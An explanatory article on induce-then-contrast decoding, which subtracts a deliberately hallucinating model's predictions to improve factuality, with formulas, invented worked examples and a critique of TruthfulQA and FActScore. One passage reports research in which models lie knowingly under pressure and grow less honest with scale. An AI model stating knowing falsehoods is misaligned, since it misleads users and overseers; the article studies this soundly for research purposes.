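# Improving factuality by decoding away from a model induced to hallucinate

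## The idea of decoding away from an untruthful model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Most attempts to reduce the falsehoods change how developers train the model or supply it with documents to draw on. Decoding away from an untruthful model works while the model is writing. An engineer deliberately makes a second version of the model that states falsehoods, called the induced model, and runs it beside the normal one, called the main model. The method marks down each candidate word according to how probable the induced model makes it, which should make the main model's output more factual. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its name with a method called Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD).

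### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1. At every step, the text so far passes through a stack of layers, and a final component, the vocabulary head, turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to one.

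In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the log-probabilities equal the gaps between the logits, so papers in this area use the two interchangeably. Because logarithms turn division into subtraction, "subtracting" model B from model A gives, for each token, the logarithm of how many times likelier A makes it than B does.

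Decoding is the rule that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and in the toy example it would pick the second token about a quarter of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes a known weakness of greedy decoding, which is that taking the best token at each step can miss a better sentence that begins with a slightly less probable one. Greedy decoding also tends to repeat itself. But it removes chance from the comparison, and Zhang and colleagues use it as their baseline.

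Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, whereas decoding leaves them unchanged. The lightweight form of fine-tuning relevant to induced models is low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. A square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the width used in GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 correction needs fewer than 100,000. Adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

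LoRA suits contrast well for two reasons. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original and moves away from it only as training proceeds. The original weights also stay frozen, so both models can share one copy of them, with a small add-on for the induced model. Zhang and colleagues use LoRA and report a negligible increase in memory.

### Why models state falsehoods

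In the broad sense that covers most of this literature, a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues define hallucination as text that contradicts the user's input, the earlier context or established facts, and they focus on the facts. Others use the word only for unintentional errors. The causes matter more than the label here, because a penalty that removes one kind of falsehood may not affect another.

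Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing else in the training text helps a model to work one out. The paper derives a lower bound on errors from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining (the first, long phase of training on a large body of text) should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. They argue that later training doesn't stop models from guessing because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing is the better policy.

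Other false answers come from learning the training text too well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely because people often write them. It contrasts them with errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), which the model made because it had not learned to multiply. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model gave an imitative falsehood, that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered "You smash a mirror," which is true but useless. The benchmark has 817 questions written to provoke imitative falsehoods, and it became the standard test for the methods described below.

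In 2021 the larger models generally did worse on it, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that even larger models have since reversed the trend.

Lying is different again because the model has the right answer available. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and read off the tokens that its intermediate layers favoured before the answer began. The false answers "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared there. Ren and colleagues measured lying across many models by asking about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to say something false, and comparing the answers. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60), so a model can gain knowledge without becoming more honest.

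Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie includes the intention that somebody believe it. Intentions are hard to establish in a machine, and it is enough here to define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model itself represents as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, uses the similar notion of a "knowing falsehood" and concedes that even what a model believes is hard to pin down in general.

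Subtracting the untruthful model's predictions rearranges probabilities that the main model already assigns. If the main model gives the true answer a substantial probability and a popular myth a slightly higher one, penalizing the myth can make the true answer the most likely. But if the model has no information about somebody's birthday, penalizing one wrong date will most likely promote another wrong date.

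The concept of a persona helps explain why one might expect an untruthful version of a model to be easy to make. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict, which has led to the hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate many such speakers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that later training then elicits and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that models may group speakers with shared features into personas and use the grouping to tell true statements from false ones.

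One of these characters could be a fabricator. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling personas, lists "hallucination" as a persona that makes up details to appear knowledgeable when it lacks information. If so, inducing a model to hallucinate would only require eliciting a character it had already learned in pretraining, without teaching it to fabricate. This is still a hypothesis, but it would fit the finding of Zhang and colleagues that slight fine-tuning, or a prompt alone, readily induces hallucinations.

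### Earlier forms of contrast

Contrastive decoding scores each candidate token by the main model's log-probability minus a weighted share of another model's. The early methods date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that have long been superseded, but they show what people subtracted before anyone thought of using a model induced to hallucinate.

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the prose that language models generate. Greedy decoding produced dull, repetitive text, and sampling produced text that wandered off topic. Both faults are worse in small models, so they subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model, OPT-125M, from those of OPT-13B, which is about a hundred times larger. In their example, the text so far contains the words "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", and the large model tends to repeat them. It gives the correct continuation, "1961",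 a probability of only 0.1, but "1961" scores highest after the subtraction because the small model gives it a much lower probability. A plausibility filter excludes tokens that the large model rates as too unlikely, since the subtraction could otherwise favour nonsense. Human judges preferred the results for coherence 2.6 times as often as those of a standard sampling method. Factuality was at most a by-product, although the paper notes that large models give more probability to facts that small ones have not learned.

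Context-aware decoding, described in *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), needs only one model. It runs the model with and without a source document, and subtracts the predictions made without the document from those made with it. Given a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, the original LLaMA still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won, because its training data predated the third victory. Subtracting the predictions made without the document weakens that outdated answer. On a test that used documents altered to contradict what models had learned, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. This is a gain in faithfulness to the document, so the answer will be wrong if the document is wrong.

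DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) does not need a document either. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the vocabulary head to the model's early layers and subtracted the resulting predictions from the final ones. In their example, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, presumably because it is the right sort of word, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the upper layers, so the subtraction favours "Olympia". The method raised the share of the original LLaMA models' TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points.

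DoLa works less well on newer models. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions and found that the early layers' predictions had an average entropy of 11.75. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and a perfectly even spread over that model's vocabulary would score about 11.76. The early layers therefore gave every token almost the same probability, and as Li and colleagues had already pointed out, subtracting an even spread doesn't change which token ranks first. On average, the early layers shared fewer than one of the full model's 25 highest-ranked tokens. When Yu and colleagues instead removed some middle layers and let the rest of the model run, the overlap rose to 15.5. They conclude that the subtracted model should be degraded but still informative, meaning that its mistakes have to resemble those the main model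 might make.

### A fault made on purpose

In all these methods, the subtracted predictions come from something less capable or less informed, such as a smaller network, an unfinished computation, or a model without its document. Zhang and colleagues instead deliberately gave the subtracted model the flaw they wanted to remove. DExperts, a 2021 method that both Shi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues cite, had already done this for toxicity by subtracting an "anti-expert" trained on toxic language. ICD's contribution was to induce factual errors for the same use.

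Part of their reasoning is that making a model less factual is easier than making it more factual. Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning takes a great deal of data, and it can backfire, since training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge may teach it to make things up. So they build a less factual model and use the contrast with it to improve factuality.

Zhang and colleagues want to subtract a factually weak model that "resembles the original". Resemblance matters because whatever two models have in common largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the induced model shares the main model's grammar, vocabulary and handling of the topic, and differs only in giving false statements more probability, the subtraction leaves mostly the difference between true and false. A smaller model differs in many other ways, so subtracting it rewards everything large models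 do better, including factual accuracy. In 2022, Li and colleagues had given the general advice to subtract a model that shows the behaviour to be suppressed, though they followed it mainly by choosing a small model.

Some early evidence favors subtracting a model with the targeted fault over subtracting one that is merely smaller. Chuang and colleagues subtracted the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from three larger models on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. The percentage of questions on which the best answer ranked first rose for one model and fell for the other two. Zhang and colleagues saw a steeper fall with Llama 2, from 37.8 to 28.2, when they subtracted the 7-billion-parameter chat model from the 13-billion one. Subtracting a 7-billion model fine-tuned on false answers from the unaltered chat version raised the same score from 37.6 to 46.3.

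That difference is large and in the direction the argument predicts, but it doesn't yet show that the falsehoods are responsible. The subtraction cancels everything except truthfulness only if fine-tuning changes nothing else about the model. A model trained on thousands of false answers may also pick up their length, format and tone, and the subtraction would penalise those too.

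## Subtracting the induced model's predictions token by token

To choose each token, the method gives both models the prompt and the text generated so far, and each model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The method combines the two probabilities for each token into one score, chooses a token from those scores, and adds it to the text. This requires two models with the same vocabulary and access to the full list of probabilities from each. Full probabilities are unavailable for many proprietary models, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

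### The score and its variants

Write *p* for the probability that the main model gives a token and *q* for the probability that the induced model gives the same token. The ICD score is

F = β log p − log q

where β is a positive number that the user sets. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which makes a token's final probability proportional to p^β / q. At β = 1 this is simply the ratio p/q. At β = 2 it is p × (p/q), so the main model's own probability counts as well as the ratio. A larger β gives the main model more weight, which means that contrast strength goes down as β goes up.

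Many papers write the score differently. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *HICD*, subtract a model whose attention they have deliberately scattered, and use

(1 + a) log p − a log q

Here *a* is the contrast strength, and a = 0 leaves the main model unchanged. Dividing the whole expression by *a* gives the ICD score with β = (1 + a)/a. Dividing every token's score by the same positive number doesn't change which token scores highest, so greedy decoding gives the same text under both forms. It does change how evenly the softmax spreads the probabilities, as temperature does, so the two forms match up to temperature. They are identical at a = 1 and β = 2. A contrast of a = 0.5 corresponds to β = 3, and a = 4 to β = 1.25. As *a* grows, β approaches 1, so ICD with β = 1 is the limit of infinite contrast, where the score depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

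Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) go past that limit in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*. Their method, RCD, puts the weight on the induced model and scores each token by log p − λ log q, which corresponds to β = 1/λ. They tested values of λ from 1 to 2 on TruthfulQA and found the best balance at 1.6, or β ≈ 0.63. Higher values could raise MC2 and MC3 slightly but began to lower MC1. They attribute the drop in MC1 to penalising tokens that might have been correct.

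β means different things in different papers, so their settings are easy to misread. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, also put the weight on the induced model, but they call it β and say that it lies between 0 and 1. Yet they report β = 2.0 for biographies. Zhang and colleagues use the same value for the same task, but their β multiplies the main model's predictions. Taken literally, DHI's setting would count the induced model twice as heavily as the main one.

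| Score | Equivalent β in ICD | Score when the two models agree exactly |
|---|---|---|
| β log p − log q | β | (β − 1) log p |
| (1 + a) log p − a log q | (1 + a)/a | log p |
| log p − λ log q | 1/λ | (1 − λ) log p |

The last column matters because the two models will nearly agree on most tokens. Both give "States" a high probability after "the United", for example. If they agree exactly, ICD at β = 2 returns the main model's probabilities unchanged, as does the form with *a* at any strength. At β = 1, exact agreement gives every token a score of zero, so when the models only nearly agree, small accidental differences decide the order. At λ = 1.6 the order reverses, and the least probable token comes first.

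### When a true token overtakes a false one

Take a true token *t* and a false token *f*. The true one scores higher when

β ln p_t − ln q_t > β ln p_f − ln q_f

and collecting the terms for each model gives

β ln(p_t/p_f) > ln(q_t/q_f)

The method is meant for cases where the main model gives the falsehood a higher probability than the truth. Both logarithms should then be negative, so it is easier to invert the fractions and write the condition as q_f/q_t > (p_f/p_t)^β. The ratio of the falsehood's probability to the truth's must be larger in the induced model than in the main model. If the main model makes the falsehood twice as likely as the truth, the induced model must make it more than twice as likely at β = 1, and more than four times as likely at β = 2.

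So the induced model must be wrong in different proportions from the main model. If the proportions are the same, subtracting its predictions changes almost nothing, and at β = 2 it changes nothing at all.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization*, derive the same condition for models that describe images, using the form with *a*. In their example the main model says "Dogs" where the picture shows benches. The contrast removes "Dogs" when the gap between the logits for "Dogs" and "Benches" is sufficiently larger in the induced model than in the main one. (They describe it as simply larger, but their formula multiplies the main model's gap by (1 + a)/a, which is β again.)

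They also extend the condition to several false tokens by adding up the gaps, and they call the result necessary but not sufficient. A large gap for one false token can offset a small gap for another in the sum, but the true token has to outscore each false token separately. In the paper's example, the correct word for a picture is "People" and the main model's first choice is "Table". Contrasting with a version of the model that saw a distorted image removed "Table", but "Fork" became the top choice.

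The score depends only on *p* and *q*, so contrast cannot add information that neither model has. For example, if neither model has information about a person's birthday, penalising one wrong date only makes the other dates more likely.

An exception is possible in principle if the induced model has learned the right date and avoids it because it is right. The model would then give that date an unusually low *q*, and the subtraction would push the date to the top. But the induced model normally starts as a copy or close relative of the main model, so it is unlikely to have learned many facts that the main model hasn't.

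### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate ICD with the question of how many times the basketball player Derrick Rose has won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award, to which the correct answer is one. The original model assigns more probability to "Two", and the induced model does so more strongly, but "One" becomes the most likely token after the contrast. The probabilities in the table below are invented but follow this pattern. The last two columns give each token's share of the final probability if these three tokens are the only candidates.

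| Token | p (main) | q (induced) | p/q | p²/q | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| "one" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| "three" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The main model makes "two" 1.125 times as likely as "one", while the induced model makes it 4.3 times as likely. After the subtraction, "one" scores higher if the induced model's ratio exceeds 1.125 at β = 1 or 1.27 at β = 2, so the greedy answer changes from "two" to "one" at either setting.

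"One" gets a larger share at β = 2 because the share of "three" falls sharply. This happens even though the contrast is weaker and the lead of "one" over "two" shrinks from 3.9:1 to 3.4:1. At β = 1, the main model's low probability for "three" doesn't count against it, and "three" ends up almost level with "two". At β = 2, that low probability counts against "three" again.

"Three" can cause the same trouble as "Fork". Suppose that the induced model has learned to predict "two" but not "three", and gives "three" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.15. At β = 1, "three" now scores 0.10/0.02 = 5, higher than the true answer. At β = 2, it scores only 0.5, lower than the true answer. An induced model that makes one kind of mistake too reliably can therefore leave other mistakes with high scores, and a weaker contrast reduces this risk somewhat.

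### The plausibility filter

We can now add a nonsense token, such as a fragment of an unrelated word, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.0001. Both models give it very little probability, but the main model gives it ten times as much as the induced model does. At β = 1 it therefore scores 10, against 2.67 for "one", and takes about 71% of the final probability. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens like this. Their probabilities are so small that the ratio between the two models' values is largely noise, and some tokens will have a high ratio by chance.

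At β = 2 this token scores only 0.01, too low to be chosen. To outscore "one", it would need a *q* below about one in a million, roughly a thousandth of the probability the main model gives it. That is much less likely, but it could still happen in a long text, because so many tokens compete at every step.

Zhang and colleagues address this problem with the plausibility filter from Li and colleagues' contrastive decoding, which keeps a token only if its probability under the main model is at least some fraction of the most likely token's. With the fraction set at 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so "two", "one" and "three" pass and the nonsense token doesn't. The method sets the score of every excluded token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of zero. Zhang and colleagues also give a broader reason for the filter, which is that the induced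 model still has good grammar and common sense, and penalising all its predictions would penalise those too.

The filter also determines when contrast can have any effect. If the main model gives its most likely token a probability above about 0.91, the remaining tokens share less than 0.09, so none can reach a tenth of the top token's probability. Only the top token passes the filter, and the induced model cannot affect the choice. Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage because it preserves the main model's confident predictions, but it also preserves confident errors. If the main model gives a popular myth a probability of 0.95, the induced model cannot change the output while the filter is set at 0.1, however closely its errors match the myth. The method can promote a correct token only if the main model already gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

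With greedy decoding, the filter alone changes nothing, because the most likely token always passes. With sampling, it changes the output even without the subtraction, because it removes unlikely tokens that would occasionally be picked. It is therefore important to test the filter separately from the subtraction. For models that describe images, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the benchmark gains to such changes in decoding behaviour rather than to fewer hallucinations.

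The published formula for ICD's filter has a flaw. Zhang and colleagues describe the filter in terms of probabilities, as above, but their equation applies the fraction to logits. The two versions are not equivalent, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change which tokens pass the logit version. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and so probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a fraction of 0.1, the probability version keeps all three, while the logit version has a threshold of 0.2 and excludes the third. If 10 is added to each logit, all three pass. If 5 is subtracted instead, the logits become −3, −4 and −5 and the threshold becomes −0.3, which excludes every token, even the most likely.

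They presumably meant the rule as described in words. Sheng and colleagues write it correctly using log-probabilities. A token stays if its log-probability is at least the highest log-probability plus the logarithm of the fraction, which is equivalent to the rule on probabilities. But Guo and colleagues were still printing the version with logits in January 2026.

### The settings that ICD uses

Zhang and colleagues use different settings for their two main tests. On TruthfulQA they set β = 1 and the filter to 0, following the DoLa paper. For writing biographies they set β = 2 and the filter to 0.1, based on preliminary experiments. They used the same values for DoLa and contrast with a smaller model in each test, but they don't report a separate search for the best values for those methods.

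The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA doesn't need a filter against nonsense tokens, because the model doesn't generate any text. The benchmark supplies the true and false answers, and the method only scores them. A filter could even distort the scores. The main model didn't write the answers, so they may contain words to which it assigns low probability, and filtering out one such word would send the whole answer's score to minus infinity.

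Adding up F over the tokens of an answer, with β = 1 and no filter, gives

log P(answer) − log Q(answer)

where P and Q are the probabilities that the main and induced models give to the whole answer. This is a pure likelihood ratio (before any rescaling by the softmax at each step). It has a real attraction. Long answers and rare words lower the probability under both models, so these effects mostly cancel, unless the fine-tuning has changed which lengths and phrasings the induced model favours.

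The drawback is that a very unlikely answer can win. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the main model gives a myth a probability of one in a thousand and the induced model gives it one in a hundred, for a ratio of 0.1. The true answer gets one in a million from the main model and one in ten million from the induced model, for a ratio of 10. The true answer wins easily, even though the main model is a thousand times more likely to write the myth. A good score at this setting therefore shows that comparing the two models helps to tell true answers from false ones, but not that the combination would write the true ones. Most of ICD's published evidence comes from this setting.

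For biographies the model has to produce its own text, so the scoring has to take the main model's probabilities into account and the filter has to exclude nonsensical tokens. The resulting change can be small. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat was asked for a biography of Vasily Chuikov, a Soviet general. With greedy decoding it gave his dates as 1904–1982, and with ICD it gave the correct dates, 1900–1982. The rest of the opening that Zhang and colleagues print is identical.

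They also reversed the contrast, so that it favoured what the induced model favoured. The output was grammatical but absurd. It had Chuikov studying quantum mechanics at the "University of Chuikov" and graduating in 2031. This is a single example that they selected, but it suggests that the difference between the two models is related to fabrication, and that the sign in the formula is correct.

### When the contrast penalises the truth

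The overtaking condition works in both directions. The contrast can also replace the main model's right answer with a wrong one if the induced model favours the true token by too wide a margin. This may happen when a fact is so well known that the fine-tuning failed to dislodge it. For example, the main model might give the true token 0.90 and a false one 0.05, while the induced model gives them 0.95 and 0.01 (these numbers are also invented). At β = 1 without a filter, the true token scores 0.95 and the false one scores 5, so the contrast selects the false token even though the main model was confident and correct. Raising β to 2 would prevent this, because the true token would then score 0.85 and the false one 0.25. A filter of 0.1 would also prevent it by excluding the false token.

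Harder cases arise when the main model is unsure. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a question from Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, about when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built. The correct answer is 1995, and a common wrong one is 1986. The two years first differ at the third digit, so the answer depends on whether "9" or "8" scores higher after "19". Sheng and colleagues report that contrasting the main model with an induced model built as in ICD suppressed the correct "9", while using their own induced model, which they train on harder examples, did not.

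Their explanation is that ICD's induced model had become less confident in "9", so "9" was penalized too heavily. As stated, this contradicts their formula. The score subtracts a multiple of log *q*, so if *q* for "9" falls and nothing else changes, the score for "9" rises.

Subtracting the induced model's predictions can turn a right answer into a wrong one if fine-tuning lowers the probability of the wrong answer even more than that of the right one. Suppose the correct digit is "9", and the main model gives "9" a probability of 0.50 and "8" a probability of 0.40. Fine-tuning on assorted false answers has moved much of the induced model's probability to other digits, leaving 0.40 for "9" and 0.20 for "8". The induced model gives "9" a lower probability than the main model does, but that probability is now twice that of "8", compared with 1.25 times in the main model. The scores for "9"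 and "8" are therefore 1.25 and 2 at β = 1, and 0.63 and 0.8 at β = 2. The contrast selects "8" at both settings, and the filter doesn't prevent this because both digits are plausible enough to pass it.

So an induced model can lose confidence in the truth, and subtracting its predictions can still penalize the truth. The outcome depends on which errors gain the probability that the truth loses. Sheng and colleagues report that their induced model gave "8" more probability than the main model did and "9" less, as the overtaking condition requires. An induced model that is simply confused, or wrong in ways the main model never would be, can do harm even though it is thoroughly untruthful.

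One way to limit the harm is to apply the contrast only where the main model is uncertain. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematical reasoning in *Thinking by Subtraction*. At each step they average the negative log-probabilities of the few most probable tokens. This average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others are then very improbable, and low when several tokens have similar probabilities. They subtract, using the form with *a*, only when the average is unusually low compared with recent steps. Otherwise the main model decodes normally. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.75% to 78.75%.

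DeCoRe, which Wang and colleagues cover in their survey, follows a similar principle. It contrasts a model with a copy that has some components masked, and uses entropy to guide the contrast. Jiang and colleagues describe the masking as a way to make the copy hallucinate, so the copy is a kind of induced model.

Tang and colleagues subtract the predictions of the same model when it is given a damaged version of its own reasoning, with placeholders in place of the tokens it was most confident about. That model isn't deliberately made untruthful, so their results don't show whether gating would help ICD. Gating would probably prevent some losses like the one with the well-known fact, including at steps where the main model is fairly confident but not confident enough for the filter to rule out every rival. It wouldn't help with the Hall of Fame example, where the main model is uncertain and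 the subtraction would still be applied. Like the filter, it would also fail to correct a misconception that the main model is confident in, because no subtraction would be applied there.

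## How gains in factuality are measured

Most of the evidence for ICD and its successors comes from two tests. TruthfulQA compares how a model rates true answers and popular misconceptions, and FActScore measures the share of a generated biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. Scores on both can rise for reasons largely unrelated to factuality.

### Choosing between true and false answers

TruthfulQA's questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues began with questions that they expected some people to get wrong, and dropped those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Each question comes with a set of true answers, a set of false answers and a source. An outside researcher who tried to pick the true answer from a pair on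 100 of the questions disagreed with the answer key on 7, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the researcher's mistakes.

In the multiple-choice form, three scores summarise the probabilities that the model assigns to the supplied answers. Guo and colleagues write them out as formulas, which amount to the following:

MC1 = 1 if the best true answer is more probable than every false answer, and 0 otherwise

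MC2 = (total probability of the true answers) / (total probability of all the answers)

MC3 = (number of true answers more probable than every false answer) / (number of true answers)

Papers report the average over all questions as a percentage. The original definition of MC2 is the share given here, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as a check on whether the true answers have more probability than the false ones, which would make it a yes-or-no score.

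Take an invented question in the style of the benchmark, "What did Vikings wear on their helmets in battle?", with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Status | P (main) | Q (induced) | P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing, the helmets were plain." | true, best | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 |
| "Nothing." | true | 0.030 | 0.030 | 1 |
| "Horns." | false | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.25 |
| "Wings." | false | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

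The main model alone gets an MC1 of 0 because "Horns" is more probable than the best true answer. Its MC2 is 0.040/0.065, or about 0.62, and its MC3 is 0.5 because one of the two true answers is more probable than both false ones. If we ignore the rescaling by the softmax at each step, ICD at β = 1 without a filter scores each answer by P/Q. This raises MC1 to 1, MC2 to 3/3.75 = 0.80, and MC3 to 1.

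MC1 and MC3 depend only on the order of the answers' probabilities, but MC2 also depends on how far apart those probabilities are. If we square the main model's four probabilities, their order stays the same but MC2 rises from 0.62 to 0.70. A decoding method that only exaggerates the model's existing preferences can therefore raise MC2 on questions like this one and lower it where a false answer dominates. MC1 and MC2 can also move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues applied DoLa to Llama-2-7B-Chat, MC1 fell from 37.6 to 33.0 while MC2 rose from 54.6 to 60.8.

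Small differences also call for some caution, because one point of MC1 is about eight questions. Several of the improvements over ICD that later papers report are only a few points.

### Judging the answers that a model writes

Lin and colleagues intended the open-ended version to be the main test. The model writes an answer to each question, and human judges rate its truth and informativeness separately. The second rating is needed because an answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truth. The best GPT-3 setup in 2021 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%.

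Human judging is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned two GPT-3 models to predict human ratings, one for truth and one for informativeness. When they left a family of models out of the truth judge's training data, the judge still agreed with human ratings on 91% to 96% of answers from the largest model in that family. Agreement dropped to 80% when GPT-3 had a prompt that led it to write long answers. For example, the judge wrongly marked as false the answer that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale. Lin and colleagues also found a strong bias towards rating longer answers as informative. A decoding method that changes the length or phrasing of answers could therefore shift these ratings without changing what the answers assert.

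Even so, model judges seem to be a better measure than multiple-choice scores. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a study of truthfulness in several languages, found that their verdicts correlate more closely with human judgments.

Sheng and colleagues ran the open-ended version, and their results show that the truth rating can be very misleading by itself. Contrast with a smaller model gave 70% true answers, compared with 63% for ICD, but only 19% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 41% for ICD. They point out that the judge tends to give refusals the top score for truth.

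### Counting supported claims

A biography usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed splitting it into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Chuikov was a Soviet general born in 1900" would become three claims, about his nationality, his profession and his year of birth. A person or a model then looks for support for each claim in Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

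(number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

and the FActScore of a model is the average over all the people for whom it produced a biography. Refusals don't count towards the average.

Min and colleagues paid people to do this for biographies of 183 people. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and its precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those at the beginning. Because the human checks cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one model splits the text and another checks the claims against retrieved passages. Its estimates of the overall score were within 2% of the human result. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic version with ChatGPT as the checker.

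FActScore measures only precision, which a model can raise by writing less. Suppose a biography contains 40 claims and Wikipedia supports 24 of them, for a score of 60%. If the model omits the 15 claims in which it has the lowest confidence, 5 of them true and 10 false, 19 of the remaining 25 claims are supported. The score rises to 76%, although the reader learns five fewer true things. Refusing to write about obscure people also raises the average.

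Papers therefore usually report two more numbers, the response rate and the number of claims per response. Of the Llama 2 chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.8% and the 13-billion one 52.5%. But the smaller model wrote a biography for only 37.5% of the people, compared with 77% for the larger one. Multiplying the averages gives rough counts for every 100 people requested. The smaller model produced about 1,090 supported claims and 620 unsupported ones, and the larger model about 1,520 and 1,380. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. ICD's gain on this test was 2.5 points, much less than the gap between these two models, so even modest changes in what a model declines or leaves out could matter.

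Three other tests appear in this literature. FACTOR measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the true continuation of a passage than to false variants of it. Its expert subset has only 236 items, so one item changes the score by about 0.4 percentage points. TriviaQA consists of questions from trivia websites. Natural Questions consists of questions that people have asked, with short and long answers that annotators marked. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, papers usually report exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

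### Known faults

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, January 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions, though Turner's working implementation got about two thirds. The tree exploits relationships between the answer options. If two options are paraphrases, such as "Horns" and "They wore horns", neither can be the only correct answer, and the option that differs from all the others is often the true one.

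*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a reply from the benchmark's own team, introduces a version with one true and one false answer per question and recommends it over the original. Models performed very similarly on the two versions, but nearly all did better on the new one, which suggests that the extra options in the original had not been giving them useful clues.

These shortcuts are possible only if the model sees all the options together. In the form that Zhang and colleagues used, the model scores each answer separately, so odd-one-out reasoning can't explain ICD's gains.

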